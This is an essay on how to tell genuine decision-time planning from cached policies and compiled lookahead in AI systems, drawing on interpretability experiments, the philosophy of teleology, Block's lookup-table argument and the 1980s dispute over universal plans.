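# Operational criteria for telling genuine planning from compiled lookahead heuristics in AI

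## What planning and compiled lookahead are

Planning means choosing what to do by working out where the available actions would lead. A chess program plans when it examines the opponent's possible replies before it moves, and a route finder plans when it compares roads before recommending one. In both cases a programmer wrote the planning procedure, so we know it is there. Neural networks are harder to classify. Developers train them on examples or by trial and error, and the trained network may seem to look ahead when it plays a game or operates software, although nobody wrote a planning procedure into it. Training may have produced a planner inside the network, or a large stock of good responses that make planning unnecessary. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in animal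 research, where habits and several other mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks like planning. The distinction matters for AI safety because some accounts of how a system could become dangerous assume that it reasons its way towards a goal.

Two delivery robots work in the same office building. The map robot carries a floor plan and, before each trip, traces the possible routes and picks the shortest. The table robot carries a table that lists which way to turn at each junction for each destination. An engineer filled in the table by running the map robot's route-finding program once for every combination. As long as the building doesn't change, the two robots make the same turns, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from a record of those turns. If a builder closes a corridor and someone marks the closure on the floor plan, the map robot takes another route. The table robot has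 no way to record the closure, so it keeps driving up to the barrier until someone recomputes the entries.

Computer scientists were comparing these two designs in the 1980s. Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (1989), in *The Compilation of Decision Models*, set a program that computes beside one that compiles, for a decision such as whether to treat a patient for a suspected disease. The computing program keeps a weight for each finding: the logarithm of how much likelier that finding is with the disease than without it. It adds up the weights and recommends treatment when the total exceeds a threshold

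W* = ln(p*/(1 − p*)) − ln O(H),

where O(H) is the odds of the disease before any evidence comes in, and p* is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. The compiling program does these sums in advance for every combination of findings and stores the verdicts. Ten yes-or-no findings take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries and thirty take more than a billion, so a practical table has to leave some evidence out. A table that covers everything gives every patient the same recommendation as the sum. But suppose the disease becomes rarer. In the computing program one number changes, O(H), and every later recommendation takes account of it. In the table any number of verdicts may now be wrong, and nothing in it shows which.

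As long as nothing changes, the lookup table is often the better design, because looking up an answer is quicker than working one out. Brains seem to use the same shortcut. According to *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021), reusing stored decisions saves computation but leads to slips of action when the stored values are out of date. For a trained network, any situation missing from its training also counts as a change.

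### Plans, models and search

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives the most usable definitions. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. By that definition, even the table robot has a plan, because its table entries already determine its next ten turns, though nothing in the robot encodes those turns together. A plan representation is an internal state that does encode future actions or outcomes before they happen.

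Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan causally represented when it meets two conditions. The first is prediction: a simple statistical model m can read the system's later actions off its present internal state, so that

a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k),

where z_t is the internal state now, s_k is a situation that may arise later and a_k is the action the system takes there. The other condition is causality. When researchers alter z_t, the later actions have to change along with the model's reading of them.

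Search means generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A system can have a plan without searching. For example, a driver can follow a memorised route without comparing it with others. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect, with low confidence, that their own network does something similar. They found a plan that drives its moves, but no mechanism that decides between rival plans.

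Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say a system is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The memorised route doesn't qualify because it involves no evaluation. They leave open how the system makes its predictions because they study model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error without being given an explicit model of its environment.

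The dispute about neural networks concerns decision-time planning, which means choosing an action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions at the moment of choice. Platt's university course slides, *Planning and Learning*, define planning more broadly as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, which is a rule that assigns actions to situations. The engineer who filled in the robot's table was planning in this broader sense. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "background planning" for cases where an agent does this work for itself, away from the real environment.

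To predict consequences, a system needs a transition model, which is internal information about which state follows from which action. Information about the present state is not enough. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for when a network represents the state of the world, and deliberately leaves the effects of actions to later work. A chess network could meet those criteria by encoding where every piece stands, without encoding where the pieces would stand after a capture. Accurate prediction does not establish that a system has a transition model either, because a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next position in noughts and crosses, as Li et al. point out.

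A cached policy is a stored mapping from situations to actions, either a literal table or a compressed set of rules of thumb. Compiled lookahead is a learned rule that picks the action lookahead would have picked, without working out possible futures at the time of choosing. The idea is old in AI. Russell (1989), in *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, described methods that transform knowledge into more efficient forms with approximately the same behaviour, along a range from fully declarative to fully compiled.

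In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the judgments of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. Stockfish estimated the winning chances of every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, producing about 15 billion estimates at up to 50 milliseconds each. To play, the program runs the trained network on each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. Nearly every game soon reaches positions absent from the training data, so the network must have learned some general rule from Stockfish's estimates rather than just memorized positions. The program around the network contains no explicit search, but something like lookahead may still occur between the network's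 layers.

### Four simple controllers

Four simple controllers make good standards of comparison, and the delivery robot could run on any of them.

A feedback device senses how far it is from the goal and acts to reduce the distance, a correction engineers call negative feedback. A thermostat works this way, and so would a robot that always drives towards a beacon in the destination room. The device needs no transition model and recovers well from a shove, but it gets stuck wherever the route to the goal first leads away from the goal. Pereira and colleagues used this weakness in their study of mice, selecting mazes by computer so that heading straight for the goal and following the shortest path would often require different turns.

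The table robot stores a table of responses, but reinforcement learning often stores numbers instead of actions. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) explain in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that a temporal-difference learning agent keeps an estimate, for each state, of all the reward still to come. After every step, the agent moves that estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It can't tell from the stored number which rewards contributed to it or where they were. When a reward moves, the estimates for states along the route stay the same until the agent corrects them on new trips.

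The third controller combines a stored map of expected future states with current rewards. Researchers call the map a successor representation. For each place s it holds M(s, s′), the time the robot can expect to spend at each place s′ if it starts from s and moves in its usual way, with later time counting for less. The value of a place is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where the sum runs over all places s′ and R(s′) is the reward now available at s′. If the parcels move to another room, only R changes, and the robot's very next choice can be right without any search. A closed corridor defeats it. The entries of M are long-run totals from old trips, so they go on favouring routes through the closure until the robot has driven the affected routes afresh.

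A forward searcher stores individual steps, each recording where an action leads from a given place and what reward is there. When it has to choose, it combines these steps into possible routes, adds up the reward along each and takes the best. New information about a parcel or a corridor affects its choices immediately, provided the stored steps are updated. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

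### Reading and editing a network

An engineer can open the robot's program and see which controller it runs. In a neural network, the engineer finds only two sets of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the values the units take while the network processes an input, and they vary from one input to the next. A compiled rule is stored in the weights, while a plan for the present situation, if it exists inside the network, has to appear in the activations.

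To test whether a network's activations encode a particular piece of information, such as the room a robot will enter ten steps from now, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts that information from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a coefficient and add up the results. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

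An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. For example, a network might have memorized the robot's table, with activations that encode the current junction and the destination. Because the network always makes the same turn for a given junction and destination, those two facts determine where the robot will be in ten steps. A probe may well predict that location even though the network has computed only the next turn.

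One safeguard, used by Bush and colleagues, is to train a second probe on the raw input and measure how much better a probe on the activations does. Li and colleagues build a similar check into their definition, calling a model "learned" only if an equally simple function of the input could not recover it. Neither safeguard rules out by-products. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), on story-writing language models, warns that decodable information about the future may reflect anticipation or may merely be useful for the current prediction. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which probes language models for words they have yet to write, uses the careful term "planning-compatible representations" for what such a probe finds.

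Evidence of use requires an intervention: the researcher changes the network's activations or weights and watches what happens to its behaviour. Patching copies activations from one run into another. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, the experimenters pair prompts that lead a language model to name different animals, and transplant activations from one prompt to the other. Ablation removes a component or a piece of information. Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction. Taufeeque and colleagues steer with the smallest edit that lifts a probe's reading to a chosen level α. If h is the list of activations and p the list of the probe's coefficients, they replace h with

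h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p).

One of their probes predicted the player's future moves fairly well, but edits made through it changed the player's action as intended only about 7% of the time.

Interventions can also mislead, because an edit that damages unrelated information may change behaviour for the wrong reason. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires edits to be selective and compares them with random and wrong-target edits. Even an edit that passes these checks does not show how the plan originated. A memorised itinerary that a network loaded into its activations at the start of each trip would satisfy both of Taufeeque and colleagues' conditions for a causally represented plan.

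### Degrees of planning

Planning can be genuine in some respects and not in others, because at least three things vary separately: whether a system represents futures, whether it compares alternatives, and whether it does this when it chooses.

The successor representation stores only totals about the future, such as how much time the robot will probably spend in the mail room, and not the order of the turns that lead there. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) places the resulting behaviour between habit and fully goal-directed action.

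A system can also compare options without representing their futures. The chess program of Ruoss and colleagues scores every legal move before choosing one, but it need not represent any later position to do so. The driver with the memorised route is the opposite case, representing a long future but comparing no alternatives. Most working planners combine search with stored evaluations. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) models a decision-maker that searches only the branches where further thought is likely to be worthwhile and relies on cached values for the rest. The strongest chess engines likewise combine search with a network's stored evaluations of positions. It is reasonable to say that these engines plan, but not that all their skill comes from search.

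Timing is the least clear-cut of the three. Russek and colleagues discuss agents that replay past or simulated steps between real ones and use them to update their cached values. With enough replay, such an agent adapts to a moved reward or a closed corridor much as a forward searcher does, even though it only consults stored values when it acts. With too little replay, or in a truly novel situation, it performs no better than an ordinary cached learner. If a corridor closed one afternoon, a delivery robot that recomputed its table every night would fail a detour test that afternoon but pass it the next morning.

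## The criteria from the teleology debates: feedback, persistence and plasticity

Teleology means explaining things by their purposes or goals, for example by saying that a salmon swims upriver in order to reach the stream where it hatched. By the 1940s many scientists distrusted such explanations, because they seemed to make a later event (the arrival) the cause of an earlier one (the journey). Over the next few decades a number of engineers, biologists and philosophers tried to make them respectable by defining goal-directed systems in ordinary causal terms. Most based their criteria on observable behaviour. If one of these criteria separated planners from cached policies, researchers could test neural networks very easily, without looking inside them.

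### Negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. Its model was a torpedo that homes in on its target, which qualifies because its final condition is contact with a ship. A clock doesn't qualify, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands don't move towards a final position.

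"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the remaining error steers each movement. A snake striking at a frog has a goal, but its strike is not teleological in this sense because it ends before a signal could travel from the snake's eyes to its muscles and correct the aim. Behaviour with feedback can still fail, since a machine that overcorrects swings further to each side in turn until it misses altogether. The paper compares this to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

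They also divided feedback behaviour into non-predictive and predictive. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, since the thrower has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's.

This is the closest the behavioural criteria come to planning, but the cat's path doesn't show how the cat arrives at it. A pursuer can intercept a target moving in a straight line at a steady speed by turning so that the target's compass bearing stays constant while the distance shrinks. Following this rule doesn't require estimating where the target will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of how behaviour is produced. Their "behavioristic" method relates an object's inputs to its outputs and ignores the structure in between.

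### Plasticity and persistence

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff replaced the error signal with a more general idea, directive correlation. Suppose a person walks into the delivery robot's path from the left or the right, and the robot swerves the other way and gets past. To reach the room (G), the robot has to swerve in a direction (R) that matches where the person ends up (E). E and R are directively correlated with respect to G when some earlier state influences both, and variations in that state would have changed E and R together so that G still followed. Here the earlier state is the side from which the person approached. The definition is counterfactual, as Tugby (2024) points out in *The property of goal-directedness*, so the matching has to hold for approaches that never happened as well as for the one that did.

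The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), concentrated on the variety of those circumstances. A system's initial state e and the surrounding conditions f together determine a chain of events. Some conditions lead to the goal Γ and others don't. Braithwaite gathered the favourable ones into a class, the variancy:

φ = { f : the chain that starts from e under conditions f ends in Γ }.

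Behaviour is plastic when φ has more than one member, so that the system can reach the same goal in different circumstances and by different causal chains.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, combined plasticity with persistence in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and defended the combination in lectures in 1977. Bedau gives Nagel's definitions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A system is plastic with respect to a goal if it can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if it can, within limits, adjust its behaviour to events that threaten to keep it from the goal. Nagel added a third condition, which Suppes (1980) summarises in a review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*: the variables that control the process must be independent. Within their normal range, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the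 same moment.

Nagel's standard example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. In the simplified physiology that Bedau retells, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If W is the amount of water in the blood, then

change in W = release by the muscles − removal by the kidneys + disturbances,

where the disturbances include drinking and sweating. After a long drink the concentration rises above 90%. The kidneys then remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly until the concentration comes back down. After heavy sweating both rates move in the opposite direction. The process is persistent because these adjustments cancel any disturbance that isn't too large. It is plastic because the blood can return to 90% from above or below, through many combinations of the two rates.

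The two rates are independent because no law of nature links them. A given rate in the kidneys is compatible with any normal rate in the muscles. Their independence is harder to see because a healthy animal's organisation makes them move together.

Tugby explains that on this kind of theory, whether a system has a goal depends on how it works now, not on its history or its designer's intentions. Even a missile that came together by accident could have a goal. Likewise, whether a cached policy has a goal doesn't depend on whether an engineer, a training run or luck filled in its table.

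### The marble in the bowl

Nagel needed the independence condition because of cases like a marble in a bowl. The marble is plastic because it rolls to the bottom from any side, and persistent because it returns there after any push that doesn't knock it out, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel thought that if the marble counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would too, and the concept would distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that a faulty regulator would then count as aiming at whatever wrong state it settled into.

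Another response is to say that a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. But then undiscovered animals would have no goals, and Bedau notes that caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

Most of Bedau's paper tests whether some version of Nagel's extra condition can exclude the marble without also excluding the kidneys. The simplest version requires that at least two independent variables control the system. It excludes an idealised pendulum but admits one that hangs from a rubber band, because the band's length varies with the temperature, which is independent of gravity. Most real pendulums meet the condition for similar reasons.

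Requiring both independent variables to be restoring forces, as the kidneys and muscles are, doesn't exclude a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the centre. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood. It doesn't help to require that the restoring forces be independent of the disturbing ones either, because a regulator that works properly matches its response to the disturbance.

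In a 1977 reply to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, Nagel proposed his own repair, which was to discount any match that the system's organisation produces. The example was James Watt's governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed. Once the governor is unhooked from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau answers that the marble also passes this test, because smashing the bowl ends the match between disturbance and restoring force.

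A defender of Nagel could reply that the governor has a part that registers the engine's speed, while nothing in the bowl registers the marble's position. This difference seems real, but it concerns the mechanism, and Nagel wanted a definition in terms of behaviour. Bedau thinks that definitions in terms of internal causal structure, such as feedback loops, have the same problem.

The last proposal is that the causal route from disturbance to correction must not be too simple or direct. Bedau replies by describing a pendulum with a balloon, a rubber band and an electromagnet, powered by a distant waterfall and kept at a temperature that depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal route is very indirect, but the device still has no goal.

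Bedau argues that the marble is not goal-directed because its behavior lacks value. If an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that helped it keep its balance, the marble's return to the bottom would be good for the animal, and the marble would then be part of a goal-directed system even though it rolled exactly as before. Bedau offers value only as a necessary condition, and a critic may object that it brings back the kind of notion that Nagel and others hoped to do without. Value also can't separate planners from cached policies, since the map robot and the table robot deliver the same parcels to the same people, who benefit equally. The conditions that Bedau rejects can't separate them either, because none of them requires prediction or the comparison of options.

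### The cat at the empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler raised a different objection in 1959. A cat crouching in front of a mousehole seems to have a goal even if there is no mouse. But an absent mouse can't send the cat any signals, and no chain of events leads from the crouching to a catch. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The overcorrecting machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues described also never reaches its target.

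The natural reply is that the cat is after a mouse because it would chase and catch one if one appeared. Tugby shows that this counterfactual is hard to turn into a definition. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the owner would offer the cat salmon and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The counterfactual would then be false, even though the cat was waiting for a mouse.

We could add the condition that the cat's state of mind stays the same, but obstacles outside the cat could still stop it. A bird of prey may always wound its victims without killing them because their shadows confuse it, but its goal is still to kill. Woodfield considered adding the condition that no obstacles are present. However, a list of every possible obstacle would never end, and defining an obstacle as anything that prevents success reduces the claim to "the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped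 it".

These counterexamples weaken the definition more than the test. An experimenter can repeatedly release mice in front of the cat, with no salmon in the room, and learn a good deal about what it is waiting for. This is compatible with Tugby's preferred view, on which goal-directedness may be a real property that explains how a system would behave, so the behaviour can be a symptom of the goal without constituting it.

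Scheffler also pointed out that the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. Its crouching is equally consistent with seeking a mouse, a bird or the cream, so its behavior does not single out one goal. Experiments can narrow the choice. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton change their depth over the day. Light and oxygen normally vary together in the water, so the plankton might be tracking either. Wright argued that experiments with artificial lamps can show that the goal is steady light. He thought the benefit of steady light was a steady supply of oxygen, whereas Okasha thinks it is more likely to be escape from predators. But each such experiment rules out only one candidate, and there is always another that has varied with the goal in every trial so far. Even if an experimenter identified the goal, they would still not know whether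 the animal plans how to reach it.

### Wanting, programs and inner representations

Several writers concluded that something other than behaviour must determine whether a process is goal-directed. For Woodfield, the core case of having a goal is wanting something, and other processes count as goal-directed when an inner state sufficiently like wanting produces them. Nagel objected that a tadpole also develops reliably towards a final state, the adult frog, although nothing in its genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees about the tadpole, but thinks Woodfield may be right that talk of goals in biology is partly anthropomorphic.

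The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed that an evolved program guides a goal-directed process. The program exists before the process begins, so nothing in the future has to cause the process. In Okasha's account of this view, feedback only makes the process more precise. Some programs are closed, with all their instructions in the genes, and others are open to change through learning.

This is close to a biological version of a cached policy, because the organism carries out instructions that past selection has stored. Mayr also had a separate category, purposive behaviour, for cases in which an animal mentally represents a goal and acts to attain it. His distinction between the two comes closer than any other in this literature to the one between cached policies and planners, although an animal could represent a goal without working out a route to it.

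Nagel objected to Mayr's theory partly because the knee-jerk reflex follows a program but has no goal. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes 2012) explains that the reflex lacks persistence. Nagel also objected that nobody can observe the program, so our judgments about goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this second objection confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. Okasha objects to Mayr's theory for a different reason, which is that genes respond to their surroundings too much for the genome to be a fixed set of instructions.

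Suppes sided with Nagel in 1980, arguing that we attribute goals to behaviour without being able to examine an internal program that controls it. That was a fair description of animals at the time, but it is much less true of neural networks, because researchers can record every activation and change any weight.

Daniel McShea, another biologist, explains goal-directed behaviour by a larger structure outside the system. On this view, the chemical gradient around a bacterium directs it towards food and turns it back whenever it strays. This account fits a robot that drives towards a beacon, because the beacon's signal surrounds the robot in the same way. It is less clear how it would apply to a robot that works out a route through corridors it can't yet sense.

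Okasha doubts that the processes in these debates form a single natural class. The mechanisms by which a tadpole turns into a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its stream have almost nothing in common, and understanding one doesn't help explain the others. The only behaviour they share is reliably reaching an end point. But people often abandon a goal halfway, and theorists still count their actions as goal-directed.

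Okasha concludes that if these processes have any real unity, it must be internal, and that the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. If they share no such state, goal-directedness may be something people project onto nature. Okasha says Nagel took for granted that goal-directedness is objective. But in a passage from *The Structure of Science* that Suppes quotes, Nagel leaves the matter open, noting that physicists before Newton also regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

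Tugby is sceptical of the appeal to representation, because it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally contain representations of their goals. Even if the appeal succeeds, representing a goal isn't enough for planning. Okasha describes one way such a representation could work, in which the system compares the state it represents with its actual state and acts to change the actual one. A thermostat that compares the room with a set temperature arguably does this. The table robot also represents its goal, since it has to hold the destination in memory to find the right row of its table. Neither system represents the steps between its present state and the goal, or what would follow from a different choice.

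One of Okasha's examples is very close to compiled lookahead. The hunting spider *Portia* takes detours around obstacles even when it must lose sight of its prey on the way. It seems to study the terrain before it sets off, as though choosing a route. On Louise Barrett's account, which Okasha follows, experiments show that it does not plan. At each moment it moves according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and this rule of thumb leads it along the most direct route. If that is right, a rule without lookahead can produce even a detour that first leads away from the goal.

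### Applying the criteria to the four controllers

A thermostat that can both heat and cool a room meets all three behavioural criteria. It works by negative feedback. It is persistent, because the heater runs for longer if someone opens a window in winter. It is plastic, because it can reach 20 degrees from a cold room or a hot one. It also satisfies Nagel's 1977 version of the independence condition, for the same reason as Watt's governor. If the sensor is disconnected from the heater, any room temperature is compatible with any amount of heating.

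The table robot does at least as well. Suppose its table stores, for each junction j and destination g, the number of moves still to go, D(j, g), and the robot always drives to a neighbouring junction where this number is one lower. It arrives from any starting junction j after D(j, g) moves, so it is plastic. If someone carries it to another junction k, it arrives after D(k, g) further moves, so it is also persistent. D also measures the remaining error and controls every move, which is all that negative feedback requires.

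A temporal-difference learner's stored values can serve the same purpose, except that they rise as the goal gets nearer. A neural network that has compressed the table into its weights will behave the same way wherever its outputs are correct. A table fits Sommerhoff's directive correlation particularly well, because the criterion requires the right response for each circumstance, and a table lists circumstances with their responses.

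The successor representation and the forward searcher also pass, so the criteria put all four controllers in one class and don't separate decision-time planning from compiled lookahead. They do separate goal-directed behaviour from that of a clock or a robot that turns at random, subject to the problem of the marble.

One could try to save these criteria by treating them as matters of degree. Nagel's definition of persistence includes the words "within limits", and the closed corridor example showed that the map robot's limits are wider than the table robot's. Perhaps a planner is a system whose plasticity covers a wide enough range of disturbances.

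It is hard to say how much plasticity is enough, though, and an engineer can always extend the table. If any of 20 corridors might be closed, there are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. A robot with a separate table for each could handle them all, provided it could sense which corridors were closed. That many tables would take a lot of storage, so wide plasticity is some evidence of planning. How strong that evidence is depends on what the system encountered in training, which none of the three criteria takes into account.

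A system can also plan without meeting these criteria. A robot might compare several routes, choose the best and then drive it with its sensors switched off. Like the striking snake, it would get no feedback along the way, so a shove at the second junction would send it to the wrong room. Another robot might find a corridor closed, work out that the long way round would take an hour, and give up because the parcel isn't worth an hour's battery. Its planning would make it less persistent than the beacon follower, which keeps pushing against the wall.

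Most of these theories weren't meant to identify planners, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted one analysis of behaviour that covered both machines and living things. Nagel rejected the view that goals require intentions because it left out organisms that have none, as well as parts of organisms and inanimate systems. A criterion that excluded the thermostat would have been too narrow for their purposes.

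Okasha points out that researchers who study animal minds use "goal-directed" in a much more demanding sense than Mayr and Nagel do. Mayr and Nagel count an insect flying towards a light as goal-directed, but in research on animal cognition it is a standard example of behaviour that isn't. Those researchers usually ask whether an animal changes its behaviour when the outcome loses its value or the action stops producing it.

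## What theory says behaviour can and cannot reveal

The criteria from the teleology debates do not distinguish planners from cached policies, perhaps because those criteria are too crude. A longer or cleverer series of behavioural tests might do better, but an argument from the philosophy of mind implies a limit on how much better any such series could do.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply a capacity to behave in certain ways. He focused on a version of this view based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. According to this version, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever the judge might type is intelligent.

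Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Typing speed and English vocabulary are both limited, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out how a particular person would reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next message, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can handle any question the judge could ask, including those the judge never asks, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

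The same construction works for planning. Suppose a planner always makes the same choice after the same observations, receives one of k possible observations at each step, and faces a test that lasts T steps. It can meet at most

k + k² + … + k^T

different sequences of observations. Someone could run the planner on every one of them in advance and store its actions. The resulting table would pass every test of that length that the planner passes. A closed corridor or a moved parcel is just another sequence with its own entry. The table could even store how long the planner paused before each move. If the experimenter runs a longer test, a larger table will pass that too.

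Behaviour alone can't prove that a system plans, because the planning may have happened earlier and somewhere else. Block gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his moves are evidence of the grandmasters' thinking rather than his own.

Philosophers still dispute what Block's machine shows about intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. A similar argument is harder to make about planning. One can reasonably hold that intelligence is an ability, however a system comes by it, but decision-time planning is by definition a process, so a table that skips the process doesn't plan, no matter how well it performs.

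### How large would the table have to be?

Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. The objection that it couldn't be built comes from the number of possible conversations. Block considers an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

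Someone who studies a real neural network has a different question. They want to know whether this network contains a table, and for that purpose size matters a great deal. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined has 1.29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and trained on 900,000 levels. Assume that a typical level has 40 floor squares and 4 boxes. The boxes can occupy the squares in

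40! / (4! × 36!) = 91,390

ways, and the player can stand on any of the 36 squares left over. That makes 91,390 × 36 = 3,290,040 states per level, or about 3 trillion over all the training levels.

A literal table needs an entry for each state. Storing one of four moves takes two bits, so the table needs about 6 trillion bits. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, the network can hold at most 41 million bits, which is too few by a factor of more than 140,000.

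This count favours the objection, since a good player never visits most of those states. A table that stored only 50 positions along one solution to each level would need 45 million entries and 90 million bits. That is only about twice what the network could hold, and some compression might make it fit. But this table would be useless after a single unexpected push, and neither table would have entries for levels outside the training set.

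The parameter count doesn't rule out compressed heuristics. For a delivery robot in an open hall of 400 squares, a table with an entry for each pair of starting square and destination needs 400 × 399 = 159,600 entries. The one-line rule "drive east or west to the right column, then north or south to the right row" gets the robot there just as quickly. In Sokoban, a rule against pushing boxes into corners that aren't targets applies across an enormous number of states. The network has room for thousands of rules like this, but whether any collection of them would play as well as the network does is an empirical question.

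To save memory, Block suggested a hybrid machine that combined a relatively small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. That program, about 200 lines long, looked for key words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them. A trained network that doesn't plan is more likely to resemble this hybrid than a pure lookup table.

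Block also discusses opponents who define intelligence as giving sensible replies without the required resources growing exponentially. He thinks they have conceded his main point, because their definition now includes a condition on what happens inside the machine. Anyone who uses the parameter count to argue against the lookup table has likewise gone beyond behaviour and measured the system, even if they haven't looked at how it works.

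### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s AI researchers had a very similar argument about robots. Marcel Schoppers had proposed in 1987 that a robot's designers should work out beforehand what it ought to do in every possible situation, so that the robot would only need to recognise its situation and look up the action. Schoppers called this a universal plan, and illustrated it with a robot that tries to stack blocks while a baby wanders about knocking them over. An ordinary plan fails as soon as the baby interferes because it is a fixed sequence of steps, but a universal plan already has an entry for the resulting situation.

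*Universal Planning* (Matthew Ginsberg, 1989) defines a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, which rules out stopping to think. Such a plan is a cached policy that covers every situation, and Ginsberg argued that the table needed to store it would nearly always be too big.

Ginsberg then compared the number of universal plans with the number of electronic circuits that could store them. With n yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ situations, and each can trigger any combination of the robot's a actions, which gives (2^a)^(2ⁿ) plans. A circuit has g logic gates, each of which has two inputs and belongs to one of 16 types. The 2g + a connections in the circuit can each start from any gate or sensor, so there are at most

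16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of that size. There can only be a circuit for every plan if g grows roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. For a robot with a single action and 20 sensors, these formulas require about 31,000 gates. With 30 sensors they require about 20 million.

This count is weak because it covers all functions, and the great majority of them assign actions to situations arbitrarily. The useful ones might be unusually compact. Ginsberg accepted this in principle but doubted it in practice. His example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nils Nilsson had found a compact universal plan for it, but only by giving the robot special sensors that reported how much of the word it had built and which block it had to move first. Ginsberg thought that working out what those sensors reported was the hard part of the problem.

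Ginsberg thought chess was an even worse case for universal plans, because moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move. He also thought Schoppers had underestimated the problem posed by a baby who keeps knocking over someone's blocks. The person might carry two blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice could depend on whose baby it is.

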